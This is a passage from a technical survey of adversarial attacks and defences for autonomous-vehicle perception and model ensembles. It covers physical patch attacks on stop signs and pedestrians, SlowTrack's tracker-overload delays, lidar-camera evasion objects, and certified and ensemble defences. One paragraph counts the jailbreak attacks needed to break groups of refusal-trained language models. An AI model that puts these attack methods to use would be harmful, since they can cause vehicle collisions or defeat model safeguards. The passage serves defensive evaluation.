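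A phantom obstacle needs to appear for only four frames, or 0.2 seconds, before the tracker accepts it. The tracker then keeps it for up to R frames after it vanishes, where R is six. A larger R protects better against missed detections but makes phantoms last longer. With R at 40, as in one research tracker, a phantom can remain for up to two seconds after it vanishes from the detections. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, lists persistence and closeness to the vehicle as conditions for a false lidar object to cause braking.

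### Stop signs, pedestrians and the 2023 study

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how often hiding attacks get through this whole chain. They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often a detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then simulated a car whose detector missed the sign at the same rates and which used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and common controllers. They ran each attack ten times at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

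None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign, although the most successful one hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average. That average is misleading because the detector, YOLOv2, could not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, so nearly all frames in every distance band from there to 45 metres counted as successes for the attack. An unaltered sign would score 66.4% on the same measure.

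Another attack, on YOLOv3, had an average success rate of 53%, but the detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 20 and 15 metres. At 30 mph, the car's camera captures about seven frames over that stretch. If the errors are independent, there is an 86% chance of four detections in a row in those seven frames alone. Under the same assumption, once the tracker is following the sign, the chance of losing it because the detector misses six given frames in a row is below one in a million.

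The researchers then redesigned the attacks. They trained the patterns on sign sizes in the proportions in which a camera sees them during a real approach, and only for distances at which a detection could still affect braking. The redesigned attacks were far more dangerous:

| Detector attacked | Frames in which the sign was hidden, before and after redesign | Stop signs run before | Stop signs run after |
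|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% figure required a further adjustment to the pattern. The attack on YOLOv5 had a lower average success rate than the original attack on YOLOv2, but it was enough to make the car run every sign at 35 mph.

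A published T-shirt pattern led to collisions with pedestrians in 47% of runs in its original form and 82% when redesigned. With the original pattern, the average collision rate rose from 7% at 25 mph to 80% at 35 mph. Other attacks also affect the whole vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites road-surface patches that made lane-centring systems leave the lane within a driver's reaction time.

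The car's braking and tracker settings also changed the outcome. When the car braked at 6 m/s² from 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 never succeeded. When it braked more gently, at 3.4 m/s², the attack made it run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance from 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack works best.

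These simulations may understate the danger because they dropped detections at random, frame by frame. Real misses probably cluster, since consecutive pictures have nearly the same angle and light, and a cluster is more likely to outlast the tracker's memory than the same number of scattered misses. But the attackers had full access to the detector, which is rare with a commercial car.

### Commercial sign recognition in real cars

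*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. To find out how general such attacks are, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from popular US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They used the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world. For each attack, they created patterns against two publicly available detectors and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph signs.

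They drove each car past the signs three times on a rooftop car park at 5 mph, in sunny weather. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, the attack failed every time in 28 and succeeded every time in two. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. Both successful attacks were on stop signs and against the same car, which still recognised altered speed-limit signs.

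#### What the cars remembered

To explain the low success rate, the researchers showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store it, whereas an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

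If an approach has m such moments and an attack succeeds at each with probability x, a hiding attack succeeds overall with probability xᵐ and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If x is 0.5 and m is 5, these probabilities are 3% and 97%. The researchers applied a more detailed version of this calculation to one paper's attacks on six detectors that the attacker could not access, and got success rates of 12.4% for the hiding attack and 64.2% for the appearing attack. A fake sign is therefore a more serious threat than a hidden one to a car with this kind of memory, but the road test covered only hidden signs.

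Memory of detected signs can't fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without this memory resisted all six patterns used on it, while the car that failed had it. Poor transfer from the public detectors to the commercial ones probably contributed a lot.

The low speed of the test also matters. The number of moments m is d/(v·t), where d is the distance over which the car can see the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If d is 30 metres, t is one second and an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding at each moment, it hides the sign on 24% of approaches at 5 mph but 79% at 30 mph. Three failed runs at walking pace are therefore weak evidence about how the attack would perform at normal road speed. Even if speed made no difference, three failures in three runs would rule out only success rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

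### Errors that persist: results from 2026

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (*Dynamic Deception*, 2026) created errors that lasted long enough to affect a car. They designed a pattern that looked like a red camellia but that detectors classified as a stop sign. At full size on a signpost, it stopped a simulated car. On one pedestrian's T-shirt, it was too small and failed in all ten runs. They then put half the pattern on each of two T-shirts, so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. The car drove on when the two pedestrians stood still, but came to a full stop in up to 50% of runs when they walked alongside it at about its speed. The attack requires a slow car and careful positioning, but not access to the car's own model.

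An attacker may also falsify data that vehicles share about what they see. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) shifted the reported position of a real vehicle into or out of the victim vehicle's lane. The false position caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and delayed necessary braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the victim was still driving at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left before impact. A dedicated check on reported positions detected the attack in all 22 runs, so this channel may be easier to defend than the camera.

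Newer driving systems use a single network to turn sensor data into a path, without a separate detector and tracker. They are also vulnerable to patches. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a single printed pattern raised the DiffusionDrive planner's share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. On one recorded drive, a patch with a random texture did not change collision rates, so the harm came from the optimised pattern and not just from blocking part of the view.

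### Late perception and SlowTrack

With a perception delay τ, a car's stopping distance is

v·τ + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs 16.8 metres to stop if it starts braking after 0.05 seconds, and 31.1 metres if it starts after 1.08 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car with the shorter delay stops about three metres short of them. The car with the longer delay travels 15 metres before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at over 40 km/h.

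In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) delayed one camera system by 1.08 seconds by filling its tracker with phantom objects. Detectors usually limit the number of objects they report per frame, so the attack spreads the phantoms over time. It makes boxes appear in one region of the image for enough frames to create tracks, then moves to another region, returning to each before the tracker deletes the old tracks. If the detector reports at most N boxes per frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for R frames, the tracker can accumulate about R·N tracks. Comparing these with N new boxes takes about R·N² comparisons per frame. With N at 5 and R at 4, that is 100 comparisons, whereas tracking two real pedestrians takes four.

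In simulation, the attack caused a crash in 95% of runs across four tracking systems and two situations, one with another car changing lanes and one at a junction with a stop sign. Two attacks that overload only the detector caused crashes in about 30% of runs on average, and there were no crashes without an attack. However, the attack assumed full knowledge of the detector and altered the digital image, and the simulator received a measured delay instead of the attacked images.

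Smaller changes cause much less delay. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked newer detectors that do not need non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes. When one fixed pattern changed each pixel by at most 8/255, the detector and the tracker ByteTrack together took 9% to 47% longer but missed no deadlines. At 32/255, one combination took almost seven times as long and missed 62% of its deadlines. Removing the vulnerable step from the detector had therefore moved the overload to the tracker.

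### TrackShield: on time and almost blind

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) limits the work inside the tracker. It always caps how many tracks and detections enter each matching stage. If the workload looks abnormal, it also limits new tracks. If the anomaly lasts, it deletes young or weakly matched tracks. In the main timing test, the caps allowed at most 564 comparisons per frame.

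The next table combines results from separate speed and accuracy tests on the same street scene. The accuracy test had 12,075 appearances, where an appearance is one real object in one frame.

| Condition | Tracking time per frame | False appearances reported | Real appearances missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 ms | 1,175 | 3,860 |
| No attack, TrackShield | 4.35 ms | 1,162 | 4,007 |
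| SlowTrack, no defence | 139.90 ms | 189,508 | 8,263 |
| SlowTrack, TrackShield | 6.27 ms | 36 | 12,047 |

The defence restored the speed of the whole system, reducing the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%. But the tracker reported only 28 of the 12,075 real appearances, far fewer than without the defence. With a looser deletion rule, thousands of phantoms returned and the tracker still missed over 95% of the real appearances.

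A tracker that delivers wrong output on time is safe only if the car can detect that the output is unreliable. If the planner treats an empty list of objects as an empty road, the car will drive on at full speed. Without TrackShield, hundreds of phantoms per frame might at least make the car brake. Gu and colleagues argue that prompt but degraded output gives a fallback the chance to respond, which is a good reason to use TrackShield if the vehicle treats its activity as an alarm. With a high threshold, the anomaly response was active in 91.2% of attacked frames and 0.5% of ordinary ones. At 20 frames a second, 0.5% is still one alarm every ten seconds on average, so the car should react only when the anomaly persists. Nobody has tested whether this prevents collisions.

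The researchers also did not test adaptive attacks, which could target computation that the caps don't limit. They did find one such weakness, in a tracker that compares objects by appearance. This tracker analyses every detection before TrackShield's cap applies, so it still took almost 11 seconds per frame under attack.

#### A cap in a crowd

Capping the number of tracked objects is most dangerous in scenes with many real ones. In the busiest of seven test scenes, the tracker followed an average of 41.5 objects without an attack. The attack raised this only to 50.2 and slowed the system by 6%, so there was little to defend against, but TrackShield still reduced the number of tracked objects to four.

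TrackShield makes this worse by keeping high-confidence detections and tracks with a long history first. A child who steps out between parked cars has neither, and during a sustained anomaly the defence deletes every new track. The caps also come from the 99th percentile of ordinary frames in the same scene, and a car on an unfamiliar road would not have those frames. If engineers calibrated a cap of 20 detections on quiet streets, a crossing with 35 pedestrians would lose 15 of them even without an attack.

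Engineers could instead set the cap as high as the deadline allows and keep the objects that are nearest or most likely to cross the car's path. They would still have to test this ranking under attack, because an attacker could place phantom objects directly ahead. If the cap forces the car to discard nearby objects, the car should treat that as a loss of perception and slow down.

### Patch defences

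The simplest patch defences look for suspicious regions in an image and cover them before the detector runs. This can help against a sticker on a large object, but an attacker who knows how the defence picks out regions can design a less conspicuous pattern. The defence may also cover a real sign or a brightly dressed pedestrian, which could make the detector miss them and create the same hazard as an attack.

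Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid having to find the patch. Their defence uses a set of masks large enough for at least one to cover the patch completely, wherever it is. It then classifies the image as follows:

1. It applies each mask in turn and classifies every masked image. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and combines it with every mask in the set.
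3. If all these doubly masked images get the same answer as the first mask gave, it returns that answer. Otherwise it discards it.
4. If no minority answer survives, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose the classifier labels a clean stop sign correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, some mask M covers it, and the classifier outputs "stop" with M in place. If the majority label is "speed limit", the label under M is in the minority, but the defence accepts it because adding any second mask still gives "stop". The defence rejects a wrong minority label because adding M as the second mask changes the label to "stop". It therefore returns "stop" whatever the patch looks like. Testers can certify a labelled image against every patch up to the chosen size by checking all the pairs of masks in advance.

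On ImageNet, the method reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. On a 224 by 224 image, such a patch is about 32 pixels wide. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), which aims to reduce the computation such defences need, a mask must be at least as wide as the patch plus the step between masks, minus one pixel. A step of 33 pixels therefore gives 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. Four masks would be enough if each were 128 pixels wide, but each would then hide a third of the image.

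Even when all the answers agree, the defence must classify the image 36 times, once for each mask. At 27.4 milliseconds per classification, the speed of the larger model in the GateDrain study, running them one after another takes almost a second. The defence would cause the same kind of delay as SlowTrack unless the vehicle has enough hardware to run them in parallel. The certificate also applies only to classifying an image, not to finding every object in a street. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to images with several labels. The guarantee does not cover a poster over the whole sign, since a mask that covers the poster also hides the sign.

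When they detect a possible patch, some certified defences only raise an alarm. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can then force the model to abstain all the time, which is a serious problem in a car without a human driver.

The per-frame protection a vehicle needs depends on the hazard. If a car remembers signs, a defence against attacks that hide them has to work only once per approach. With four chances and a 40% success rate at each, it reveals the sign on 87% of approaches. A defence against fake signs has to work every time, so the same 40% rate blocks the sign on fewer than 3% of approaches. These figures assume that the chances are independent. The car must detect pedestrians continuously, because they move and it cannot rely on an old position.

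#### Training on patches

Adversarial training can optimise a patch at some position in each training image instead of making tiny changes to the image. This adds no delay when the model is in use, but may not protect against patches of other sizes or shapes. Wang and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a possible remedy in their 2023 study but did not measure its effect on driving.

The best related evidence concerns dangerous traffic rather than patches. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two planners on scenes designed to expose their weaknesses. The collision rate in simulation fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for the first planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the second. Other dangerous scenes helped the first planner less and did not help the second. Those scenes were not tailored to a planner, and their labels came from recorded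 driving that did not react to the danger. Patches used in training should therefore probably also be designed against the vehicle's own system, and engineers should judge the training by its effect on collisions.

#### Checks over time

The tracker already checks for consistency by requiring four detections in a row. This rule adds a 0.2-second delay and stops brief phantoms, but not persistent ones.

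A stronger check could compare the change in an object's apparent size with the car's movement. As a car drives from 30 metres to 20 metres away from a fixed sign, the sign's width in the image grows by half. The camellia pattern on two pedestrians who keep pace with the car hardly grows, so this check should expose it. It would not expose a poster on a post, which grows exactly like a real sign, so the car also needs other evidence, such as a map or a second sensor. A failed check should not make the car disregard an obstacle ahead, because a real pedestrian may walk at an unusual speed.

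### Measuring the whole vehicle

An open-loop test replays recorded driving and compares the system's output with what the recorded driver did. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its own output, and its actions change what it sees next. The two tests can give different results. In *Model-Aware Generation*, the untailored scenes gave one planner the best collision score on an open-loop test, but its closed-loop collision rate was no better than before.

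Collision rate is the most important measure, but the total can hide an attack's effect. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), simulated vehicles received false messages. One combination of attacks produced as many collisions as normal traffic, but seven were linked to the attack. The attack had also changed the traffic, which prevented some ordinary collisions. Testers should therefore run each scenario with and without the attack from the same starting point and trace the cause of every collision. They should also record impact speed, because braking late is less harmful than not braking.

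Stopping distance reveals danger even without a collision. Testers can measure how far the car travels between an obstacle becoming visible and the car stopping, and the minimum time to collision over that distance. They should test several speeds and braking strengths, because both decided the outcome in the 2023 study.

False emergency braking needs its own limit, both in ordinary traffic and under attack. The simulation has to include a following vehicle, or a needless stop will look harmless. Testers should also count milder needless braking, which halved the victim vehicle's speed within a second in the study of falsified positions.

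A combined score can hide these differences. *AD²* (2026) uses a common driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores 50, higher than the 40 given to a car that detects the attack and stops safely after 40% of the route.

The number of runs also limits what a test can show. These studies often use ten runs, and ten runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above 26% at 95% confidence. The 3,000 collision-free runs in the example requirement for the vehicle camera would rule out rates above 0.1%, but only for the attacks, speeds and streets the testers included.

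## Ensembles and redundant sensors: choosing the voting rule

A vehicle that relies on one camera has no protection once an attack gets past that camera's detector. A second model or another kind of sensor can catch the error if it fails on different inputs from the first. The benefit also depends on the rule that combines their outputs, and the owner should choose that rule according to which error does the most harm.

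### Three detectors, three rules

Suppose that a vehicle has three obstacle detectors with independent errors. Each misses 5% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear roads. If the car reacts to any single alarm, it misses an obstacle only when all three detectors do, which happens in 0.05³ = 0.0125% of cases. But it also reacts to every detector's false alarms, on 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97% of clear roads. Under a majority vote, it misses an obstacle when at least two detectors do:

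3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

The same formula with 0.01 in place of 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.03%.

| The car reacts to | Obstacles missed | False alarms | Detectors to fool to hide an obstacle | Detectors to fool to create a phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 0.0125% | 2.97% | 3 | 1 |
| Two alarms or more | 0.725% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| Three alarms | 14.3% | 0.0001% | 1 | 3 |

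The last two columns add up to four in every row. In general, if a system has n members and reacts when at least k of them raise an alarm, an attacker has to silence n − k + 1 members to hide an object and trigger k to create a phantom. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a rule that makes hiding objects harder makes creating phantoms easier.

Majority voting can also do worse than a single member under attack. If an attack fools each of three members half of the time, independently, it also fools the majority half of the time. If it fools each member 70% of the time, it fools the majority 78% of the time. The any-alarm rule would still catch 66% of those attacks.

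### Shared failures and why they are common

Suppose an attacker finds a pattern that makes all three detectors miss the obstacle in 2% of encounters, and nothing changes in the other 98%. The any-alarm rule then misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 = 2.01% of obstacles, about 160 times as many as before, and the majority vote misses 2.71%. Neither changing the voting rule nor adding detectors with the same weakness can bring the figure below 2%, because the car has nothing to react to when no detector reports the obstacle.

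Testing the detectors one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because each one's miss rate rises only from 5% to 6.9%. An engineer who assumed that their misses were independent would calculate the rate at which all three miss together as 0.069³, or 0.033%, about a sixtieth of the true rate.

Such failures are common because adversarial examples transfer between models. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on earlier research that explains why. Images contain patterns that help to predict the label but mean nothing to people and are easy to change. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same patterns, so one small change can mislead all of them. Partition-and-vote training avoids this problem for poisoned data because each poisoned item reaches only one member, whereas an adversarial example reaches every member.

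### Weak defences do not add up

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether combining several weak attack detectors makes a strong one. They combined three published detectors and rejected a picture if any of them raised an alarm. They then attacked the combination by searching for a small change to the picture that produced a wrong label while keeping the highest of the three alarm scores low. The average ℓ₂ size of a successful change rose from 0.11 without a defence to 0.18 with all three detectors, but people still could not see it.

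The detectors shared many weaknesses, but how often an attack transferred depended on which detector it was made against. Attacks made against either of two detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, while attacks made against the third fooled the other two only about 20% of the time. Testing only the second direction would have made the detectors look far more independent than they were.

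He and colleagues also attacked a defence that combined a general classifier of handwritten digits with specialists for the digits that attacks most often confuse. The defence treated disagreement among them as a sign of an attack. The attack needed changes about 81% larger than those that fool an undefended classifier. It made the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on the wrong answer, so unanimous agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

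Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020 were ensembles. One of them, ADP, trains its members to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. Its published accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48% under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1% of the pixel range. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, and more steps, repeated attempts and a different kind of attack brought it to 0%. Accuracy fell from 57% to under 5% for another ensemble, whose members each answered a different yes-or-no question about the picture. It fell to 1.5% for the third, a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision.

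### Training members to differ

ADP also did little to stop attacks transferring between members. Yang and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of the attacks that beat one member also beat another. Their own method, DVERGE, reduced this to between 3% and 6%. It alters a picture, say of a ship, until one member's internal activity resembles its response to a picture of a dog. The altered picture still looks like a ship, and the other members learn to label it as one, so they come to rely on different patterns from the first member. Training repeats this with each member in turn, so these differences develop between every pair.

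DVERGE made the ensemble much better at resisting transfer attacks, with little loss of clean accuracy. The ensemble remained weak against attackers who knew the weights, because each member still had its own vulnerabilities and one image can exploit several at once. Adding adversarial training helped, but against larger changes to the image the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. DVERGE therefore suits an owner who can keep the weights secret and mainly expects transfer attacks.

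Picking one member at random for each input saves computation, because only that member runs. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested this with members trained by ADP, DVERGE and a similar method. No member was robust on its own, and a better attack caused many more errors than a standard one.

More recent methods start with adversarially trained members. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, give each member extra practice on pictures about which the others disagree, since its vote would decide those cases. For one member, the weight of a picture in an important part of the loss is

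exp(μ · |h_b − h_c|)

where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that two other members give to the correct label. With μ at 5, a picture on which they agree has a weight of 1, and one on which they give 0.9 and 0.2 has a weight of about 33.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting ensemble reached 85.74% clean accuracy and 51.75% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at about 8/255. In the same comparison, an ensemble that combined adversarial training with DVERGE reached 44.27% robust accuracy, and one that combined it with ADP reached 36.05%. Diversity methods can therefore improve on adversarial training, but the best single model in the section on integrity reaches about 75%. That model used far more training data and computation, so the results are not directly comparable. However, an owner who can obtain such a model should do so before building an ensemble of weaker ones.

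Making each member of an ensemble more robust can also make the members more alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) limited how sharply each network's output could change with its input. This made each network more robust on its own, but attacks transferred more easily between them. The proposed remedy, LOTOS, reduces this transfer during training and can be combined with other diversity methods.

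*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested ordinary ensembles that detect network intrusions. They did very well on clean data, but on the set used to test robustness their balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) was 0.87, lower than that of some single models. An owner should therefore compare an ensemble with its best member.

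The voting rule also matters for certified ensembles. *CEAR* (2026) compared fixed weights with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from the members' outputs. One outlying member can barely move this median. The median certified more answers when members were confident and the attacker's changes were small, while fixed weights were more reliable against larger changes. The choice between them should therefore depend on the attack size in the threat model.

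### The rise and fall of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, "Ensemble everything everywhere" presented a defence that seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training. The defence makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and feeds them into one network. Small classifiers attached to several layers each give an answer. A voting rule called CrossMax rescales their scores and takes the third-highest for each class, so one or two fooled layers cannot push a wrong class to the top. The paper reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Attacks on the network also produced changes to the picture that looked like the target class, which many researchers associate with real robustness.

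Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 pictures from each set, with changes of up to 8/255. Each row below the standard AutoAttack result adds one improvement to their own attack:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
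| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| … on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| … with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| … with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attackers' largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing the voting rule, CrossMax, with a plain average in a copy of the system. They computed their changes to the images on this copy, then used them on the real system. This worked because CrossMax had made the gradient useless without making the network much more robust, like the rounding filter described in the section on filters. Anyone testing an ensemble should try the same substitution.

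A simple check would have shown that the original test was too weak. Zhang and colleagues describe how a tester can retrain a network's last layer so that every picture has an adversarial example nearby, then see whether the attack finds it. The attack used in the original test found only 60% of these examples.

Their own first version also had a bug, found by one of the defence's designers, that allowed changes up to ten times the stated limit. They now recommend saving the attacked pictures and checking their size and effect with a separate program.

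### Models with the same teacher

Buying an ensemble's models from different companies does not guarantee that they fail differently. Many developers train models on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), which may pass on its weaknesses as well as its skills. To measure shared weaknesses, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count how many different attacks are needed to break a chosen share of a group of models. They search for one input that fools as many models as possible, set aside the models it fools, and repeat with the rest. Voting cannot help if one attack breaks the whole group.

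Groups of handwritten-digit classifiers took more attacks to break when their members differed in design and training than when they differed only in their random starting weights. When 20 varied classifiers then learned from the same teacher's labels, far fewer attacks broke 85% of them, though each one alone was about as robust as before.

The same tendency appeared in language models that should refuse harmful requests. Breaking all eight models in one group took 5.4 attacks on average at first, 4.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of six, the number fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Part of the decline may come from models that began to comply without any attack, since these count as already broken. Even so, a company that uses several language models to check one another should ask which models'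 outputs they were trained on.

### Camera, lidar and radar

Different sensors are more likely to fail independently than different models that read the same image. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly its shape, so lidar should still detect the object. A laser aimed at the lidar can create false points without producing a convincing object in the camera image. But the second sensor blocks such an attack only under a suitable voting rule. If the car brakes only when camera and lidar agree, a sticker that hides a pedestrian from the camera is enough to prevent braking. Lidar is also little help with road signs, since it measures a sign's shape and position much better than what is printed on it.

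In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for one object that both sensors would miss. They began with a digital model of a traffic cone and shifted points on its surface, because changing the shape affects both the lidar returns and the camera image. After each change, they simulated what both sensors would record and adjusted the shape to lower both detectors' confidence. The finished cone looked slightly worn or broken.

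An attack counted as successful only if both sensors missed the object, so a successful attack would also defeat the any-alarm rule. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across three types of object and several fusion systems from Baidu Apollo and Autoware. In simulation at 30 km/h, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none.

The physical tests were smaller. A real car's lidar system detected a printed cube in one of 108 frames and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. To test both sensors together, the researchers printed a cone at about one seventh of full size and put it on a model road. Both sensors missed it in 18 of 20 positions but detected an ordinary cone in 19. The researchers assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the target system, but objects designed for one fusion system also worked against others about 75%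 of the time.

Of the defences Cao and colleagues tried, smoothing the sensor data worked best, but the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. In a separate test, retraining a camera model on attacked examples reduced the success rate to 69%. The attacker did not adapt to either defence, and an adaptive attacker could succeed more often. They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at different positions, but did not test either. Radar would not fully solve the problem, since its returns also depend on an object's shape. *SoK* cites later work with objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once.

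Research on fusion has made limited progress since then. Only 7 of the 48 studies in *SoK* attack systems that combine sensors, and several of those manipulate just one sensor. Papers that demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it. *SoK* notes a lack of defences that check whether the sensors' data are consistent. Such a check could compare an object's position, size and speed across sensors, and should expose many attacks on a single sensor. It would be less useful against another attack described in *SoK*, which places false lidar points where they fit the camera image.

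*SoK* simulates a phantom pedestrian that appears to both sensors by pasting pictures of real pedestrians into camera images and adding matching clusters of points to the lidar data. Almost any working system should accept such data, so the simulation is little evidence of whether someone could produce these signals on a road. To do so, an attacker would have to synchronise two signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds and overcome the camera's infrared filter.

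The type of fusion determines how much control the engineer has over the voting rule. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system matches their results. If the matching uses written rules, the engineer can choose whether one sensor's detection is enough to report an object. In early fusion, a network merges the sensors' data before detecting anything, so the voting rule is implicit in its weights. To find out how much the network depends on each sensor, the engineer has to falsify the data from one sensor at a time or switch that sensor off. If the network relies mostly on the lidar, an attack on the lidar alone may succeed.

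### Late and missing members

Running every member on every input can overload a shared server, as the section on availability showed, but it also lets the system continue when a member fails. If three members fail independently and each is out of service 1% of the time, all three are out 0.0001% of the time. This benefit disappears if they share a processor or power supply that fails. A latency attack on one member can also slow the others. Gu and colleagues' survey of latency attacks lists resource sharing among the factors that turn one model's slowdown into a failure of the whole system.

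A majority vote among three detectors can end as soon as two agree. Under the any-alarm rule, the car can brake at the first alarm, but it cannot confirm that the road is clear until all three detectors have reported a result.

The engineer therefore has to decide in advance how the car should treat a missing answer. If the car treats it as an alarm, an attacker can stop the car by delaying one detector. If the car ignores it, the same delay removes a vote. In the example with three detectors, losing one this way leaves the any-alarm rule missing 0.25% of obstacles, which may be tolerable for a short time. A majority rule that still requires two alarms misses 9.75%. If it accepts one alarm while a detector is missing, the miss rate falls to 0.25%, but false alarms rise to about 2%.

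### A rule for each property

For integrity, the voting rule should make the attacker's preferred error the hardest to cause. A malware scanner should block a file if any member flags it, and an identity check should admit a person only if every member accepts. Suppose the company in the section on priorities uses three scanners, each of which misses half of the 20 altered files a year. If their errors are independent, the any-alarm rule misses 12.5% of the files and prevents 7.5 more infections a year than a single scanner. This saves €375,000, which pays for up to 7,500 extra false alarms at €50 each, before the cost of the scanners. A majority vote still misses half of the files, the same as a single scanner. If 80% of the files that evade one scanner evade all three, the any-alarm rule prevents only two more infections than a single scanner, which pays for up to 2,000 extra false alarms.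 Majority voting is more suitable when both kinds of error are similarly harmful and each member resists most attacks.

For availability, an ensemble should usually not vote, and the extra models should share the traffic or serve as standbys. If the system needs a vote for other reasons, it should limit how long it waits for each model.

A single alarm about an obstacle on the road should be enough to make the car react, but it could slow gently after one alarm and brake hard only after two. In the example without an attack, it would slow without reason on 2.9% of clear roads and brake hard on only 0.03%. It would respond in some way to all but 0.0125% of obstacles. An attacker who fools one sensor could make the car slow down but not brake hard.

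### Testing for independence

Testers should record which members fail on each input, because separate failure rates cannot show whether the failures coincide. They can then compare the share of inputs on which all members fail with the product of the individual failure rates. With the shared weakness described earlier, all three detectors would fail together in about 20 of 1,000 attacked encounters, compared with fewer than one if their failures were independent. Confirming a very low joint failure rate takes much more testing. Even 24,000 encounters without a joint failure would show only that the rate is probably below 0.0125%.

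Ordinary data are not enough for this test, because members may fail on different normal pictures and still share a weakness that an attacker can find. Testers should make attacks against each member and try them on all the others. They should also attack all members together with full knowledge of the voting rule. The counting method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can reveal groups that fail together, but its estimate is an upper bound. A better search might break the same models with fewer attacks, so a high estimate does not prove independence.

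Sensor tests should include objects that affect several sensors, such as unusual shapes and reflective surfaces, as well as fog, low sun and a shared calibration error. The owner should repeat the tests whenever a supplier retrains a member, and run them with each member switched off in turn.

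## Fallbacks and combinations: when protecting one property weakens another

Every defence sometimes leaves a system without a reliable answer, whether because a detector raises an alarm, sensors disagree, a certificate is too weak or a work budget runs out. The system then needs a fallback, and a poor one can do more damage than the attack.

### Failing open and failing closed

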